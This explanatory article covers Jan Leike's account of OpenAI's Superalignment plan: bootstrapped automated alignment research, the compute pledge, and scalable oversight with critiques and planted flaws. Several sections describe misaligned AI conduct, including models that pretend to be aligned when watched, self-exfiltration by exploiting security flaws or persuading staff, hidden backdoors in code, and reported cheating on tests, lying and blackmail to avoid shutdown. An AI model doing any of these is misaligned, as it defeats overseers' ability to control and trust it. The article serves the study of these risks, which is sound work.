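# Jan Leike's public explanations of OpenAI's Superalignment plan, summer 2023

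## What OpenAI announced and where Leike explained it

Superalignment was a research programme that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran from July 2023 to May 2024. It aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, including when those people are not watching. A superintelligence is an AI system vastly smarter than humans, which could also run faster and in many copies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the work. In the weeks after OpenAI announced the programme, Leike explained the plan in public and answered its critics.

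Leike did his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He then spent about four years at the AI company DeepMind, where he built early versions of the method developers now use to turn language models into assistants. He moved to OpenAI in early 2021, where he worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback and its limit

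That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces several answers to the same request, and human raters mark the one they prefer. The developers use many such comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward, so that it becomes more likely to give answers that people would probably have chosen.

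In the usual version the reward model gives each answer a number, r, and its training assumes that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, and if A leads by 2 points, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula has no term for whether A is correct, so correctness affects the scores only as far as the raters can recognise it.

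Leike developed the approach for deep learning with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and he was not sure at first that it would work. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, the first of two long podcast interviews he gave that summer, he told Daniel Filan that training one neural network on the output of another was notoriously unreliable. But on many Atari games, the approach worked almost as well as training on the game's own score. The effect was more striking with InstructGPT, where people preferred a model trained with RLHF to a GPT-3 model about a hundred times larger that had not been.

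None of this persuaded Leike that RLHF would work for superintelligence. The method depends on a person understanding two answers well enough to tell which is better. He told Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that people mostly could do this in 2023 because the tasks they gave ChatGPT were not very complex. But raters do not improve as AI systems do. People already miss bugs in complicated programs, and they could not read all the output of a system doing the work of millions of researchers.

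A subtler problem is that raters who miss bugs can teach a model the wrong rule. If they mark down every bug they see, their ratings fit both "don't write bugs" and "don't write bugs that humans find". These rules differ only on bugs the raters miss, so at best the ratings cannot separate them. Where a hidden flaw makes an answer look better, a model gets higher ratings by following the second rule. Leike added that a model can also learn from the ratings which bugs people spot and which they miss, and so where a deliberate security hole would go unnoticed.

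This was a prediction about future systems, and Leike did not think it had yet been tested when he was later interviewed for Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He said alignment was still "on easy mode" because the models of the time were not really superhuman.

### The announcement of 5 July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Leike and Sutskever wrote, opened with the same prediction. They argued that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that people would not be able to supervise it reliably, and that OpenAI had no way of controlling it. A footnote added two further assumptions that might fail: that models keep behaving well in situations unlike their training, and that they cannot detect and undermine the supervision.

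The authors did not propose to align a superintelligence directly. OpenAI would first produce an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher and trusted to do that work. It would then run this system on a very large scale to work out the rest. To align the automated researcher itself, OpenAI set out three steps, with five research areas under them:

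1. **Develop a scalable training method.** This covers scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people evaluate AI work too hard for them to judge alone, and generalization, the study of how a model trained on problems people can supervise behaves on problems they cannot.
2. **Validate the resulting model.** This covers robustness, here an automated search for bad behaviour, and automated interpretability, which uses AI to explain the internal parts of a neural network.
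3. **Stress-test the whole pipeline.** This is adversarial testing: the team deliberately trains misaligned models and sees whether its checks detect them.

The plan depends on keeping the methods that make a model more aligned (training) separate from those that measure how aligned it is (validation). Leike's reason was that the team had to distinguish a system that really tries to help from one that only pretends to while people are watching, and that the two behave identically under observation. If developers trained a model on the test for pretence, it could learn to pass the test without changing in any other way. Machine learning researchers hold back part of their data for the same reason.

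Whether a method counts as validation therefore depends on how the team uses it. Leike told Filan that work on generalization could be used for training or validation. He imagined one training run that would train with scalable oversight and validate with generalization methods, and another that would do the reverse. He also said that models would not be "directly" selected on passing the validation tests. That qualifier leaves room for indirect selection, which happens when a team discards each model that fails, changes the training and tries again. The more often it does so, the weaker a pass becomes as evidence of alignment.

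The four-year deadline ran to mid-2027. When Wiblin passed on a listener's question about whether Leike expected human-level AI at that point, Leike answered that nobody knew how much time there was. He had wanted a date that was ambitious, that the team might meet, and that would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. He gave Filan a rough schedule. After two years the team should know which techniques would align the automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do, and after three it should be nearly finished with the researcher itself. If AI models were not capable enough by then, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. The team no longer existed by mid-2025, when the first two years would have ended.

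OpenAI's work on the safety of its existing products continued alongside Superalignment. Leike explained that the company's earlier alignment team had two halves. One worked on the most capable current models, and after ChatGPT's success that work spread to other teams and involved probably more than a hundred people. The other half studied problems that did not exist yet and became Superalignment.

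### Where Leike explained the plan

Leike began explaining the plan on Twitter when the announcement came out. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), published the next day, quoted him as saying that most of the old alignment team had joined the new one. Around the same time, he replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who had asked how the team would notice that it was failing. He also answered questions under the copy of the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. The questions were mostly technical and concerned whether the methods he favoured for scalable oversight had already run into problems.

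The two interviews give much more detail. Filan published his on 27 July on AXRP, his podcast for people who already follow alignment research. The 80,000 Hours episode followed in August, although Wiblin had recorded it about two weeks after the announcement. Wiblin knew of the AXRP conversation and aimed his questions at general listeners and machine learning researchers from outside alignment. So Filan pressed Leike on whether the plan was coherent, while Wiblin's audience wanted to know about deadlines, money and motives.

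Leike made a longer written case for the approach before the team existed, in three 2022 posts on his Substack: *Why I'm excited about AI-assisted human feedback*, *A minimal viable product for alignment* and *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. The interviews draw on these posts, and Filan raised a claim from Leike's writing that Leike had not yet made aloud. Asked why OpenAI published so much about its intentions, Leike said that everyone had a stake in whether superintelligence was aligned. He also called the plan "somewhat crazy", since it meant using AI to solve a problem that building AI creates, and said that if it was going to fail, he wanted to hear the best reasons why.

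### The compute pledge

OpenAI's promise of computing power, or compute, drew the most attention. The company committed to spending a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" on the problem over four years. Leike told both interviewers that "secured to date" meant everything the company could use at that moment, plus everything it had placed purchase orders for.

The pledge was therefore a fixed amount, not a fifth of whatever OpenAI might own later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the pledge would be 20 units. If the company held 1,000 units four years later, those 20 would be 2% of its holdings. People easily dropped this qualification, and Wiblin introduced the episode by saying that OpenAI was giving over 20% of its computational resources.

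Leike said that the 20% compute pledge had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, and he thought it might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. A much larger share would have raised doubts about whether the company could keep the pledge and still train leading models. The team's strategy was to turn compute into alignment. More compute would improve the AI help given to human evaluators, let automated interpretability cover the largest models, and eventually run the automated researcher. He did not claim to know how much compute this would take, and it might be less than the pledge or much more.

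An unimpressed listener of Wiblin's asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on capabilities much more than its spending on alignment. Leike replied that the pledge should instead be compared with earlier investment in alignment, and that by this measure it was an increase of far more than three times. He added that nobody had forced OpenAI to make it. This is a fair defence of the company's sincerity, but it does not answer the listener's question. If alignment has to be ready before superintelligence arrives, the speed of capability work matters as much as the absolute sum spent on alignment, and Leike gave no figure for that speed. He did say he was "pretty confident" that a good plan for using more compute would get more.

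The team was small by comparison, with about 20 people that summer, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year. He thought it unlikely to exceed 100 people within the four years, since most of the growth was to come from copies of the automated researcher. When Wiblin remarked that this must mean an extraordinary amount of compute per person, Leike corrected him, saying that the compute was for the alignment problem and that other teams might end up using much of it.

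### What became of the pledge and the team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, within days of each other. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn's (2024) investigation for *Fortune*, reports that the company then told the roughly 25 people who remained that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, by Holmes, reports that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm.

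Leike gave his reasons on X, formerly Twitter. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked him and promised rigorous testing and more safety work as models grew more capable.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share of compute. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between revisions. Five of these sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever stopped directing the team, which lost the one person with enough standing to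 argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. All the sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, they put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

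The wording of OpenAI's pledge makes it harder than it should be to settle whether the company broke it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years and nearly all of it in the last. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the pledge when it closed the team after ten months. And if the compute was for the problem and not for one team, as Leike had told Wiblin, then compute used on the problem outside the team would also count. But the refused requests are hard to reconcile with the pledge as Leike understood it in the summer of 2023, which was that compute would be available when the team needed it. By his own later account, it sometimes was not.

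Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, in 2024. On his undated website, he says that he co-leads its Alignment Science team and that the team is working out how to align an automated alignment researcher, using methods that include scalable oversight and generalization. His title may have changed since. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, named Evan Hubinger as the company's alignment science lead in September 2026.

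## The goal: an AI system that does alignment research

Leike expected the automated alignment researcher to take over one type of task at a time, rather than replace whole employees one by one, because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. People would concentrate on whatever was left. He told Filan that the tasks fell into two groups. One is the ordinary machine-learning engineering of writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. The other is deciding what alignment research to do, from large questions, such as how to make progress on interpretability, to small ones, such as what to try next after finishing a paper.

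Leike expected the AI industry to automate the engineering without his team's help, because the same skills make AI systems more capable. The team's job was to automate research decisions. He thought this would have a large effect because alignment was still a vague and confusing problem, and experts disagreed about which directions were promising.

To get a lot of work out of such a system, he said, AI would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of human work, and AI takes over 99% of it and does its share almost instantly. People still have to do the remaining 10 hours, so in the time that one project used to take, they can finish 100. At 99.9% they have one hour left per project and can finish 1,000. If AI does a fraction f of the work and the human remainder is the bottleneck, output grows by a factor of

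1 / (1 − f).

At 90% the factor is only 10, so most of the gain comes from the last few percent.

This leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking a task takes 5% as long as doing it, the factor at 99% automation falls from 100 to about 17, and at 99.9% it falls from 1,000 to about 20. Past a certain point, further automation hardly helps unless people can also check less, which depends on how much they trust the system.

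Leike's team aimed to align an AI system well enough to trust its work on alignment. When Wiblin told him that many people had read the announcement as a plan to train a really good machine learning researcher, Leike said this was not the team's job and would not particularly help alignment. He said systems that could do such research were coming whether or not OpenAI built them. A poorly aligned system might persuade people to adopt techniques that looked good but gave it, or its successors, more power. Reading its papers carefully would not be enough to prevent this, since scientists have sometimes taken decades to notice fake research.

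The distinction is a little less clear than Leike suggested, because automating the choice of research directions would itself give AI a new capability, and the team had already tried fine-tuning GPT-4 on alignment data to help with its research. But he was clear that he wanted to be ready for automated machine learning research without making it arrive sooner.

### Aligning the next model

Leike told Wiblin that he did not know how to align a superintelligence, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. He thought people could get by with solving an easier problem, which was to align the next generation of model, or "GPT-N+1". If people can do that, then so can an aligned AI system as capable as they are. This suggests a way to bootstrap:

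1. People align a system that is about as good at alignment research as the best human researchers.
2. Many copies of this system work out how to align a somewhat more capable model.
3. When people are confident that the new model is aligned enough to do alignment research, it takes over the work and aligns its own successor.

The process repeats until it reaches superintelligence. Leike expected the later solutions to look very different from the methods of 2023. Developers would have to align a superintelligence on every kind of task, not just on research, and they would want more confidence than tests could give. He hoped for mathematical guarantees about how a system learns, but did not know whether these were possible.

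Since 2022 Leike had called the first system in this chain a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest useful version of a product. The system would not have to be perfectly aligned, and it could be useful without telling people everything it knew or having access to the open internet. He also thought that alignment had more good ideas than people to pursue them, and that an automated researcher would let an organisation get more research done by buying more computers.

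The modest goal also makes it easier to accept a high alignment tax, which is the capability or resources a developer gives up to make a system aligned. A company whose chatbot is well aligned but much less capable will lose customers to its rivals. An automated researcher has no customers, and the only alternative to using one is to hire more people, which is slow. So the team could train it in ways that made it less capable, for example by rewarding each step of its work separately instead of the final result.

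This is right about market competition, but a slow alignment researcher may still finish too late if other developers use systems without an alignment tax to make AI more capable. The faster those developers move, the less tax the plan can tolerate.

### Would a useful system already be dangerous?

A system that can do alignment research must be clever, inventive and able to plan, and must understand misalignment very well. Filan suggested that this combination might be inherently dangerous. He also wondered what would be left for the system to solve if the team already knew how to build it safely.

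Leike argued that a superintelligence would be harder to align than the automated researcher because it would be more general, think faster and run on a larger scale, and each of these differences adds new problems. He made a similar case on Twitter after Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, objected that developers must solve alignment before they build human-level AI. Leike answered that alignment is not binary, and that aligning a human-level system well enough to do alignment research is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point, but asked how OpenAI would make sure that the system was no more than human-level.

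Leike mostly left the question of whether the system would be dangerous to experiment. He said it was hard to know in which order models would acquire skills as they grew. He was frightened by the prospect of a model that could lie coherently, but not by one that merely knew a lot of facts. The team could measure how good a model was at lying or escaping, and compare that with how much it helped with research. Wiblin added that developers could choose to use a model less capable than the best they could build, and Leike agreed. Such measurements could show whether useful skills come before dangerous ones, provided the model does not hide what it can do.

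People often worry that an AI system with long-run goals will resist correction, since correction would stop it from achieving them. Leike said the automated researcher would not need such goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results with a fixed recipe. Filan replied that choosing the next experiment well surely means keeping the whole project in mind. Leike agreed, but said the instructions could include the broader aims. During training, a person would judge whether a suggestion looked good at the time, so the model would never receive a reward for how a four-year project turned out.

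This does answer the question, although it makes the system only as far-sighted as the person judging it. Leike also believed that language models were unlikely to pick up long-run goals early in their initial training, which teaches them only to predict the next piece of text. Filan pointed out that much of that text comes from people who do have such goals. Leike replied that training finds simple patterns first, and that simulating a person's long-term plans is one of the most complicated ways to predict a word.

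Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, so an argument about initial training now covers less of the problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post of January 2026, Leike wrote that it had not been obvious that alignment would survive this change. Early models with a lot of this training worried him because Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In 2025 he wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about his concerns. Fairly simple changes to training then nearly eliminated behaviour such as blackmail in the company's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he concluded that the memo had not aged well.

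### Would it speed up capabilities as well?

An AI system that can do alignment research can probably also help build more capable AI. Leike accepted this, and said that companies would automate machine learning research anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and reviewed the plan before the interviews came out, found this a strange reason for optimism. If capabilities research is about to speed up whatever anyone does, that sounds like a reason for pessimism. Leike's point defends the team against the charge that it would cause the acceleration, but does not show that alignment can keep pace.

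He gave Filan some reasons to think it could. Training a new model takes months, and people could use the existing system for alignment in the meantime. Nobody knew how many easy efficiency improvements were left to find. And since far fewer people worked on alignment than on capabilities, he thought the same amount of help from automation would benefit alignment more.

The last of these depends on what "equally" means. Suppose that 10 people work on alignment and 100 on capabilities. If automation makes each of them 100 times as productive, alignment still gets a tenth as much work as capabilities. But if each field gets the equivalent of 1,000 extra researchers, the totals are 1,010 and 1,100, and alignment has almost caught up. Leike's argument works only in the second case. Because the extra researchers would be AI systems, alignment would need a large share of the computing power, which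 OpenAI had pledged but, by most accounts, did not deliver.

Leike also thought very fast AI progress was reasonably likely. He compared it with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which had improved a lot from week to week. If AI research went the same way, human researchers could not keep up, but automated ones might do thousands of years' worth of work every week. This is perhaps his best argument for the plan, since it applies even if the plan is risky. Anyone who rejects automated alignment research needs some other way to keep up with automated capabilities research, or a way to slow it down.

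### Errors along the chain and early escapes

Mowshowitz objected mainly to the bootstrap, in which model A aligns model B, which aligns C, which aligns D. He expected flaws to pass down the line as in a game of telephone. He also expected things to get worse by default, because each system is less capable than the one it is trying to align. The risk grows with the length of the chain. If each step independently has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten steps have only about a 60% chance of preserving it.

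Wiblin raised a similar worry, that the first model might be misaligned without anyone noticing, or that the process might start well and go wrong later. Leike agreed that this was the problem they had to solve. He said people would ask the first system only to align its immediate successor. They would study its results, publish them and ask others whether they were any good, rather than press a button and do whatever the system recommended. Automated tools would also monitor its work.

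These checks could repair errors as well as detect them, which the simple calculation doesn't include. But they have to work on every new model, including models more capable than the people checking them. Leike said he worried much more about knowing precisely how aligned a system was than about how to make it more aligned. So his answer to Mowshowitz's objection depended on methods the team had not yet developed.

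Wiblin's own objection was that a model might learn to break out of the lab and do enormous damage before it became much use for alignment research. Leike called this self-exfiltration, where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) out of its developer's control. It could do so by exploiting a security flaw or persuading an employee to help. Leike was "pretty optimistic" that models would do a lot of useful work first, but he gave no argument for this and said that people needed to measure models' ability to self-exfiltrate rather than guess.

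He returned to the subject that September in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*. Researchers had begun to test models for several risky skills, including persuasion, finding security flaws, helping to make weapons and training new models. Leike singled out self-exfiltration because a developer can switch off a model that runs on the developer's servers, but probably cannot recover one that has escaped, since the model can make copies faster than anyone can find them. A model that is able to escape will not necessarily try, but the developer then relies on its alignment as well as on security.

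Leike did not think an escaped model would necessarily cause a catastrophe. It would struggle to get enough computing power to improve itself, so newer models would probably overtake it. It might instead focus on making enough money to pay for its computing, perhaps through crime. Better security makes escape harder, but it also means that any model that does escape will be more capable and so more harmful.

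### The schedule and the odds

Leike expected a lot from the automated researcher. His schedule gave about three of the four years to building and aligning it, which left only one for the harder task of aligning superintelligence. When Filan asked whether the four-year goal included both tasks, Leike said that it did.

Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year before. Filan contrasted his optimism with a play-money prediction market that gave the project 15%. Leike pointed out that the market was for success within four years, which is much harder. Both numbers could be right, in which case the plan would have about an 18% chance of working by the deadline if it works at all.

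Despite the 85% figure, Leike was not confident about AI in general. When Wiblin put the chance of a very bad outcome between 10% and 90%, Leike said he would probably give the same range. Even perfectly aligned systems could be misused, or could serve companies whose interests conflicted with everyone else's.

He gave Filan five reasons for his optimism. One was that recent evidence had been better than he expected. Researchers had once thought that advanced AI would come from training agents in games, which would have taught the agents little about people. Language models learn a great deal about what people value before anyone tries to align them. RLHF had also worked surprisingly well. People preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2, to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF had taken less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's initial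 training.

His other reasons were that researchers could measure progress and so improve by trial and error, that the goal was now more modest, that evaluating research is easier than doing it, and that language models suited the work. He said most alignment research consists of reading and writing text.

The InstructGPT result is impressive, but it is better evidence of how useful the model is than of how far it can be trusted. The original GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, and Leike said it was no great surprise that people preferred a model trained on their preferences. Paul Christiano, who had developed RLHF with Leike, agreed with most of his high-level claims but thought his evidence was one-sided. Christiano wrote on LessWrong that he would have strongly expected the successes Leike counted, and that Leike left out comparable failures.

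Wiblin asked whether there was any evidence that models shared people's goals rather than merely understood them. Leike said understanding was an important first step, and getting models to care was the problem his team was trying to solve. Speaking to Filan, he compared the danger to a very competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

### How close AI had come by 2026

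In 2023 the plan lacked a model that could do the work. The team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research, and Leike said it was "just not very useful". He later wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that an automated alignment researcher was now in sight and that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. At the start of 2025 his colleagues at Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand, and a year later Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude could also run standard experiments mostly by itself, and it did most of the transcript reading used to look for bad behaviour. It had passed the alignment team's interview on coming up with research ideas.

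The effect on output was still far from a factor of 100. In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would accept that trade must think the tools make the remaining staff at least 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive.

AI took over the engineering first, while deciding what to research proved harder, which fits what Leike told Filan. In January he reported that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test for telling a good answer from a bad one, despite working on them for much of 2025. He did not think this had to stop the plan, because models could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and keeping the best, and decisions that need good judgement took up only a very small part of his team's time. By the arithmetic of 2023, though,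 if people spend even 2% of their time on such decisions and AI does everything else, output can grow at most 50-fold.

Leike also warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post, similarly said that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

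A reader of Leike's post raised the concern that if copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistakes. Neither interview had covered this problem. Human scientists correct mistakes partly because different groups work independently and make different ones. Mistakes shared by every copy may also be hard to isolate, because every task involves small judgements, such as which results to plot. Leike had suggested asking models to replicate the most interesting findings many times, which would catch chance errors but not shared ones.

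## Training on work that people cannot judge unaided

An automated alignment researcher would have to learn what good research looks like from people who often could not recognize it. Leike thought they could still teach it because he believed evaluating alignment research is fundamentally easier than doing it. His main training method, scalable oversight, uses AI to make evaluation even easier. By the summer of 2023, he was also hopeful about a second approach, in which a model learns from easy problems and applies what it learned to hard ones.

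### Is research easier to evaluate than to do?

Leike gave examples from several fields of work that is easier to judge than to do. In computer science, a computer can quickly check a solution to an NP problem, although for many of these problems nobody knows a quick way to find a solution. Fitting hundreds of exams into a timetable without clashes is one such problem. Picking a good smartphone is much easier than building one. An employer can judge whether someone is doing a good job with far less effort than the job takes, and reviewers spend much less time on a scientific paper than its authors did.

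Most of these cases have a check that alignment research lacks. Anyone can look for clashes in a timetable, a buyer can try out a phone, and an employer can see the finished work. The decisive test of a method for aligning superintelligence is to use it on a superintelligence, and by then it is too late to find out that the method was bad.

Peer review is the closest comparison, and its record is mixed. In a 2022 post, Leike cited a figure that two evaluations of the same paper agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time. If every paper has a right verdict, one of the two evaluations is wrong in the other 23% of cases, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts are wrong.

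Filan asked how the team would get a training signal when people agreed so little about what good alignment research is. Leike took the disagreement as a sign that the problem was hard and the field immature, but said that recognising a paper with a good idea and good results is much easier than writing one.

Mowshowitz was not convinced by the comparison of working hours. Painting a house takes 20 hours and judging the colour takes 20 seconds, but nearly all of the 20 hours go on painting, not on choosing a colour. Much of the time spent on a paper is similar. He also objected that easy evaluation 99% of the time is little help, because a deceptive system would hide its flaws in the other 1%. This objection is more serious, since Leike's examples are typical cases and the plan has to work on the worst ones.

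Leike knew there were exceptions. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, gave the example of asking an AI how to solve climate change. People may need to ask complex economic questions to evaluate the answer, and they may need predictions about the climate to evaluate the answers to those questions. Leike also left open how much easier it is to evaluate code than to write it if the evaluators cannot run it. Running the code would be unsafe if they suspected a hidden attack.

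### From human raters to recursive reward modelling

Scalable oversight starts from RLHF and gives the human evaluator more and more help:

1. In plain RLHF, a person looks at a model's work and judges it alone.
2. The simplest form of help is a critique model, which points out possible flaws in the work. The person then only has to check whether a flaw is real. Since people can do this, developers can train the critique model itself with RLHF.
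3. In recursive reward modelling, the person and the assistant together supervise a new model on a harder task. That model can then help people evaluate work that is harder again, and so on.

Leike gave Wiblin the example of checking a complicated textbook for mistakes. A future version of ChatGPT could browse the web, read other books and check facts, and a person would look at what it found. Each round assumes that the assistant's task is easier to judge than the task it helps with, so the method requires evaluation to be easier than generation at every level.

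Other proposals include debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which of them made the more useful statements. Decomposition breaks a task, or the evaluation of a task, into smaller parts. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and developers train a new model to imitate the whole group. In automated market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude and another looks for the information that would most change the person's mind. Leike had favourites, but he wanted to try all of these proposals and measure which worked best. He thought this was much better than arguing about it.

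Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about alignment for many years, asked on LessWrong how the schemes fitted together. He took OpenAI's work on critiques to be a continuation of debate and recursive reward modelling, both closely related to Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, and asked whether this was OpenAI's main approach. He also had the impression that other researchers had lost interest after the discovery of the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can give a long argument that must contain a mistake somewhere, but neither the opponent nor the judge can find it.

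Leike confirmed that OpenAI would keep pursuing these methods. He expected scalable oversight to help a lot in aligning a roughly human-level researcher, but not to be enough on its own. He did not really understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds. He thought there had never been a good reason to expect debate and related methods to scale indefinitely, and he did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while on tasks such as alignment research. He guessed that people had heard little about progress because language models had not been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques.

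This is a reasonable answer if the methods only have to produce the first automated researcher. But that researcher would then need to find a replacement for the methods before they stopped working.

Christiano joined the discussion and said that Leike's case for safety differed from his own. As he understood it, Leike was relying on teams of weaker AI systems to hold their own against stronger ones. Christiano was also more nervous about judging AI systems by the results of their actions. People who approve each action in advance lose the benefit of anything the AI understands and they don't, but an AI rewarded for good results may do best by seizing control of whatever measures those results. He was not sure where Leike stood on this, and expected real systems to mix the two approaches.

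### Testing evaluators with planted flaws

To compare methods of oversight, researchers need to know when an evaluation is right. One way to find out is to ask experts. For example, people who know little law could use an AI system to answer legal questions, and lawyers could then check whether the system had fooled the non-lawyers.

Leike told Filan that experts are sometimes wrong, and that the people using the AI need to know something about the subject. When his team asked non-programmers to find problems in code with an AI's help, they did not even know what to ask. Alignment is a particularly bad subject for this kind of test because its experts are few and expensive, and they disagree with each other.

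Leike preferred to test evaluators with planted flaws. A person or a model adds a subtle flaw to a piece of work. Researchers then choose the original or the altered version at random, show it to evaluators with or without AI help, and record how often the evaluators find the flaw. The original can have other flaws that nobody knows about. Researchers only need to know that the altered version is worse, so they can make the task as hard as they like.

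Saunders and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind. They trained a language model both to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise summaries. They asked evaluators to find as many faults as they could in three kinds of summary: some the model wrote, some people wrote as well as they could, and some the same people wrote with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Half the evaluators also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

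Evaluators who saw critiques found about 50% more faults. Because they might have accepted bad criticism, the people who planted the flaws checked the results. Evaluators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques, compared with 27% without them. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 71% with critiques and 73% without.

The result is encouraging, but people could do the task without help in about ten minutes, and most of the extra faults were minor. The model's critiques were also much less helpful than the ones people wrote.

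### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

A critique model might help people find flaws and still leave out many that it can detect. Leike's measure of this was the discriminator-critique gap. Researchers train one copy of a model as a discriminator, which only has to tell flawed work from sound work, and ask another copy to write critiques. In a hypothetical test, 100 programs each contain a planted flaw. If the discriminator detects 90 of the flaws and the critiques report 60, the gap is 30 percentage points, so the model can detect at least 30 flaws that its critiques do not mention.

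Work can still contain undetected flaws when the gap is small. If the discriminator detected 60 of 100 flaws and the critiques reported the same 60, the gap would be zero, but people would still miss the other 40. Leike was more concerned about flaws that a model plants on purpose. A model that hides an attack in a program presumably has the information to recognise it, so if the gap is small, another copy of the model should report it.

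This assumes that training a discriminator brings out whatever information the model contains. Leike thought it would, because the training can adjust every part of the network, and he gave a rough estimate of how much data it would need. Imagine that exactly one of a network's N neurons, the small units that make it up, is active when code is flawed and inactive when it is not. Imagine also that every other neuron matches a label only by chance, half of the time. Each labelled example then rules out about half of the remaining neurons, and after k examples the expected number of wrong ones left is about

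N / 2^k.

The expected number of wrong neurons that still match after k examples falls to about one when k = log₂ N, where N is the number of neurons. The team had studied a version of GPT-2 with about 300,000 neurons, for which log₂ N is about 18. With 25 examples, the chance that any wrong neuron still matched would be less than 1%.

Leike himself said that networks do not work like this. They spread each concept over many neurons, and each neuron responds to many concepts. The estimate also assumes that the wrong neurons differ from the right one on the examples. If a second neuron is active whenever code looks flawed to people, and people supply all the labels, more examples will not separate the two and may even favour the wrong one.

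Saunders and colleagues measured the gap slightly differently. They had the model write two answers to a question, then compared the quality of the answer chosen by the discriminator with that of the answer chosen using critiques. The discriminator chose better answers than the critique method on summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse ones on addition and a reading test. On summaries, the gap was about the same for large and small models. Part of it may not have come from hidden knowledge of flaws, since a discriminator could learn to recognise the writing style of people who often wrote bad summaries.

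### Critiques that only sound good

Filan worried that people who cannot tell good work from work that sounds good might have the same trouble with critiques. They might train a model to write critiques that merely sound right, use it to train the next model, and keep getting better at finding things that seem like problems. A discriminator could go wrong in the same way.

Leike agreed that this was one of the key things the team had to figure out. He wanted to measure how often it happened in practice, including by deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether oversight would catch it. He also suggested having AI systems plant flaws in the work. People would read why each flaw made the work worse, which is easier to check than finding the flaw themselves. When Filan pressed him, he accepted that this was not truly "ground truth", but thought it could still make researchers very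 confident.

His reply deals with flaws that people can recognise once someone explains them. A critique that only sounds good will usually fail to mention the planted flaw, so the test will catch it. The test would not catch a critique model that misses kinds of flaw nobody thought to plant, or flaws that people would not accept as flaws even after an explanation.

OpenAI later used planted flaws for training as well as for testing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to add subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and then rank several critiques of the code. They used RLHF with these rankings to train CriticGPT, a critique model based on GPT-4. Leike was a coauthor, although the paper came out after he had left OpenAI.

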